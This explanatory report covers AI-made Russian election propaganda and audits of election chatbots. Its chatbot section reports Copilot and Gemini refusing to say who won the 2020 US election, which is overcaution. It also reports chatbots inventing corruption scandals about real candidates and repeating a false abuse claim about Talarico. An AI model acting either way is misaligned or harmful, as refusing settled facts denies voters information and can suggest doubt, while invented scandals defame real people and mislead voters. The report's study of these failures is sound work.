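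X had removed 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The researchers saw no notable engagement from real users with the posts that remained. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like. On X, a group of apparent bots (automated accounts) all shared posts within the same minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. ISD did not collect Telegram channels because it thought much of the material there was for Russian speakers, so its findings apply to the operation's foreign audience on three platforms.

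Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*, which summarises ISD's study of the first quarter of 2025, mentions one exception, a post with more than 4.2 million views. One success that large can make up for hundreds of failures, so an average may understate the risk. But view counts are easy to inflate. In the German campaign, Maristany de las Casas recorded a post that had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. Another post, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments.

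The operators also made basic mistakes. Of the 269 posts about the German elections that Maristany de las Casas collected, only seven were in German, although most of the outlets they imitated were German. Some posts misspelled candidates' names or put them in the wrong party. AI can translate a script at almost no cost, so the operators may not have cared much about German voters, or they may have measured their success by the number of posts.

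By September 2026 the same network had turned to the American midterm elections. In *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, Lautman (2026) described 16 videos that urged people not to vote for Democrats. They combined real footage of celebrities with manipulated audio and a CNN logo.

Other influence operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. In late 2023, the security company Recorded Future studied a site of apparently AI-written articles from Doppelganger, another Russian campaign. Each social media post promoting the articles got a handful of views at most, according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed a range of campaigns, including Operation Overload, for the analysis company Graphika. They concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of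 production, but quality remained low and real audiences small. In 2023, researchers had expected AI to make propaganda more persuasive and harder to detect. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy considered those expectations largely overstated, though they could review only campaigns that had been detected and might have missed more convincing ones.

AI-made material can attract viewers. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) examined 354 TikTok accounts over one month and counted 4.5 billion views for some 43,000 posts, most of them made with AI. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events, apparently to collect views. Such accounts can post whatever holds people's attention, while a propagandist has to keep returning to the same message.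 The TikTok posts averaged about 100,000 views each, close to the figures that Operation Overload seems to have got from bots, so a view count alone can't show whether a video was popular or ignored.

A fake can also harm the person it depicts even if few people see it. Eric Stehr, a student who stood for the Left party in Saxony-Anhalt, appeared in videos that falsely accused him of murder, among other things. He told DW that he felt something between amusement and helplessness. He asked X to remove one of the videos, but X "saw no reason to take it down", and he planned to file a criminal complaint. In September 2026 DW also described a fake which claimed that Lars Wienand, a German reporter who covers disinformation, had found evidence of election fraud. Wienand said it was not the first time that his name and image had been misused in suspected Russian disinformation.

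The operation's small audience makes it hard for journalists like Gilbert to decide what to publish. The operators want coverage, and a story in a large magazine could reach far more people than their own posts. ISD advises the media to report on Operation Overload only if it attracts real engagement, changes tactics, or leaves enough data to reveal patterns that help platforms and users recognise its content. CheckFirst warns against reporting on isolated fakes and asks journalists to explain the wider campaign. A story about the operation's adoption of AI meets ISD's criteria because it reports a change of tactics, provided it also tells readers how small the audience was.

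## Chatbots that answer election questions

Some voters ask chatbots, programs that answer questions in conversation, when to vote, who is standing and what the candidates have done. A wrong answer is misinformation even if nobody meant to deceive. Gilbert wrote two stories on the subject for WIRED before the 2024 American presidential election. In December 2023 he reported on false answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and in June 2024 on a question that Copilot and Google's Gemini would not answer.

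### How a false answer gets sound sources

The words of a chatbot's answer come from a large language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow one another. Such a model has no information about events after its training. Microsoft therefore joined OpenAI's model GPT-4 to its own search engine, Bing. It released the combination in February 2023 as Bing Chat and renamed it Copilot later that year. An answer takes four steps:

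1. The software turns the question into a search query.
2. Bing ranks the web pages it finds and takes short passages from them.
3. The language model writes an answer from those passages and from patterns in its training data.
4. The answer appears with numbered links to the pages.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong even when the pages it links to are correct. The search may find a page about the previous election, or a passage may be separated from its date. The model may also combine facts that do not belong together, or fill a gap with something plausible. *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections*, a summary by AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, explains why the links mislead people. Bing Chat does not copy its text from its sources, but a link after every sentence, like a footnote, gives the impression that it does. Readers have to open the page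 to check whether it supports the sentence, and most people use a chatbot to avoid doing that.

### The Copilot study

*Microsoft's AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* (2023), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates Gilbert's article to 15 December. CSET fellow Josh Goldstein commented in the story. The article drew on AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), which covered the Swiss federal election of 22 October 2023 and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse two weeks earlier.

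The researchers wanted questions that voters would type, so they held a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers, computer scientists and journalists from the regions. Native speakers translated the questions. Some were basic, such as how to vote or what the polls showed. Others concerned political issues, parties and candidates, or a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet from the schooldays of Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy premier.

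The list came to 3,515 prompts, but Bing Chat's defences against automated access got in the way, and the researchers managed to run only 867 of them. By repeating many of these between 21 August and 2 October 2023, they collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people then classified 1,374 of the answers:

| Language of the question | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
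| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The "evasive" category includes refusals, answers to a different question, and answers that came with a warning that they might be incomplete, so some evasive answers were useful. Half of the answers that were not evasive contained an error (420 of 836). Overall, 24% of French answers contained errors, compared with 37% of German ones, but only because more of the French answers were evasive. Among answers that were not evasive, the error rate was 56% in French, 57% in German and 28% in English.

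The researchers asked thirteen times in German which candidates were standing in Hesse. On 21 August the answer gave an election date in January and listed Volker Bouffier, a former state premier who had left politics more than a year before. Three days later the answer was correct, and a week after that it was wrong again. Only about a fifth of the answers to this question were right, although the correct names had been online from the start. The answers to the daily questions also did not improve much as the elections came closer.

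Wrong answers often cited the Swiss public broadcaster SRF and the official portal ch.ch, even though both had correct information. One answer about the Bavarian polls claimed that Aiwanger's party had lost support after the leaflet scandal, when it had gained support.

The most damaging errors were invented scandals. On 29 September, a researcher asked Bing Chat why a member of the Swiss parliament who was standing for re-election faced corruption allegations. According to the answer, she had taken money from a lobby group for drug companies that would profit from a change in the law on cannabis medicines. The answer also described an anonymous source without documents, a firm denial from the politician and an ongoing parliamentary inquiry. All of this was false. The five links included her own website, her Wikipedia entry and news articles on sexual offences law and the killing of women.

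The question assumed that there were allegations, which invites a false answer, but someone who has heard a rumour about a candidate might well ask that way. When the researchers repeated questions of this kind, they got a different story each time, so the model was probably making the stories up rather than finding them on an unreliable website.

The researchers chose the questions, repeated some of them many times, and counted any answer with one wrong detail as an error, so the 31% figure does not measure how often real voters received wrong answers. Usually only one person classified each answer. The Hesse example is better evidence of unreliability because it does not depend on the mix of questions. A voter who got the right names on 24 August could not tell that the same question would have produced wrong ones three days earlier.

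Microsoft told the researchers that it had already made "significant improvements" and had corrected some of the answers they had complained about. The researchers checked in November with a small number of questions. Bing Chat's poll figures and its account of Aiwanger's leaflet had improved. In September, it had recommended four Telegram channels for news of the Swiss elections, three of them extremist or close to it. When asked about such channels in German in November, it refused in English. But it still invented stories in response to two of three questions about corruption. One story falsely placed a politician on an airline's board, and its sources included AlgorithmWatch, which had just published a warning about Bing Chat's false answers.

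WIRED also tried Copilot on American politics. According to Windows Central's *Unverified election claims from Microsoft's AI Chatbot ignite debate*, a question about candidates brought up Republicans who had already left the race, and one about US polling stations led to an article on Vladimir Putin's re-election plans. Windows Central contrasted these results with the election plans Microsoft had announced in November, which included more authoritative news on Bing and a tool to help campaigns protect their material from misuse. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics objected that such measures address fakes made by other people, not false answers from Microsoft's own product.

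### The question of who won in 2020

Six months later, Gilbert reported that neither Copilot nor Gemini would say who had won the 2020 American presidential election. The Decoder, an AI news site, found the same and added that neither chatbot would give the results of other elections, American or foreign. Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide. Microsoft planned to send some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot for the 2024 election.

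The companies had reason to be careful. In early 2024, experts rated five AI models' answers to election questions for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* and judged about half of them inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. A voter who believed this could lose their vote, which is much worse than spending a minute or two on an official website that a chatbot sent them to.

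That argument is much weaker for the result of the 2020 election. Joe Biden's victory had been settled for more than three years, and any reference work could confirm it, so refusing to answer prevented few errors. The refusal could also mislead people. Trump and many of his supporters still claimed that the election had been stolen, and anyone inclined to believe them could take a chatbot's silence as a sign that the result was in doubt. Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* mentions another kind of failure, in a Washington Post test that summer, when Amazon's assistant Alexa could not correctly say who had won.

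Copilot's restrictions were also uneven. On 13 September 2024, people in two households asked it whether the 2020 election had been stolen from Trump. In one, Copilot answered that there was no evidence of this and that Biden had won fairly, and linked to fact-checks, while in the other it declined to discuss elections. Gemini declined in both, with a message that it could make mistakes and that users could try Google Search.

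Copilot was doing better by the time of the election. For *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, Proof News reporters put five false rumours about voting to five AI products on 4 and 5 November 2024. Copilot clearly debunked four and declined to answer on the fifth. Perplexity, an AI search engine, debunked all five, and Google's search page showed no AI answer to any of them. So a company could do better than withholding answers, at least on rumours that fact-checkers had already addressed.

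ChatGPT did not clearly debunk any of the five rumours. When a reporter entered the claim that voting machines in Kentucky would not let people choose Trump, it asked for more details and added that officials take such claims seriously. That answer contains little that is false and might well pass a check for factual errors, but it does not refute the rumour. The test, with five rumours and 25 responses, is too small to rank the products, but it shows that a chatbot can fail a voter without giving a wrong answer or refusing to respond.

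### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Chatbots have dropped their blanket refusals of 2024. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude had begun answering questions about the midterm elections, and that a new study had found nearly a third of their answers on voting incomplete or outdated. Such questions are hard to answer because, as ISD points out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), election procedures differ from state to state and often from county to county, and they can change between elections.

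Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, ran the largest test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The questions were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were closer to what people type than questions written in a workshop would be. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

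Error rates varied widely by product. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Results also varied by language, as they had in Switzerland. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

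Across all subjects, not only voting, 5.1% of the October answers contained a clear factual error. The 2023 figure was 31%, but the questions, elections and products were different. In another 2026 study, by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The choice of questions may explain much of the gap, because a long answer about a political dispute offers more chances for a mistake than a short one about a registration deadline.

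*AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI by the American pro-democracy group States United, found that their accuracy was improving but that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The main benefit of refusing to answer election questions was that it sent people to those sites, and a chatbot can do that while still answering.

Chatbots' answers may also depend on who is asking. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had simulated users with no search history, but most real voters have one. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* described a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III that studies these differences. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

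### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably made with AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. WIRED had reported on a similar false accusation by the group against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024.

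The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, the same fault that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found in 2023. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information is difficult for AI because it changes quickly and may lack context.

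The timing helps explain the failure. When a false story is a few hours old, the only pages a search engine can find about it may be the ones spreading it. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void. The void began to close on 21 October, when the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported that the real former student had said he was not the man in the video.

Storm-1516 had benefited from chatbots before. In a July 2024 NewsGuard audit described by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, ten leading chatbots repeated the group's stories 31.75% of the time, drawing on sites such as the "Boston Times", a Russian propaganda outlet with the name of a local newspaper. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's rate for false claims in the news generally was 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later.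 By January 2026, NewsGuard put it at just over 28%. These audits focus on subjects where false claims already circulate, so the rates for everyday questions should be lower.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and once led the American government's centre on foreign influence, argues that a chatbot gives propaganda "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That is plausible, particularly for people who have heard a rumour and want to check it. But she also writes that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than any meme could, and the Talarico case does not show that. Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, so the chatbots' audience cannot be compared with the video's recorded views, which are themselves easy to inflate. Brandt also doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, and thinks it may just have benefited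 from them.

She proposes that AI companies make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning would have suited the Talarico question on its first morning, but it would have made no sense for the 2020 result, for which there had been plenty of evidence for years. To avoid both mistakes, a company has to judge how good the evidence is for each question, which is harder than blocking every question about elections.
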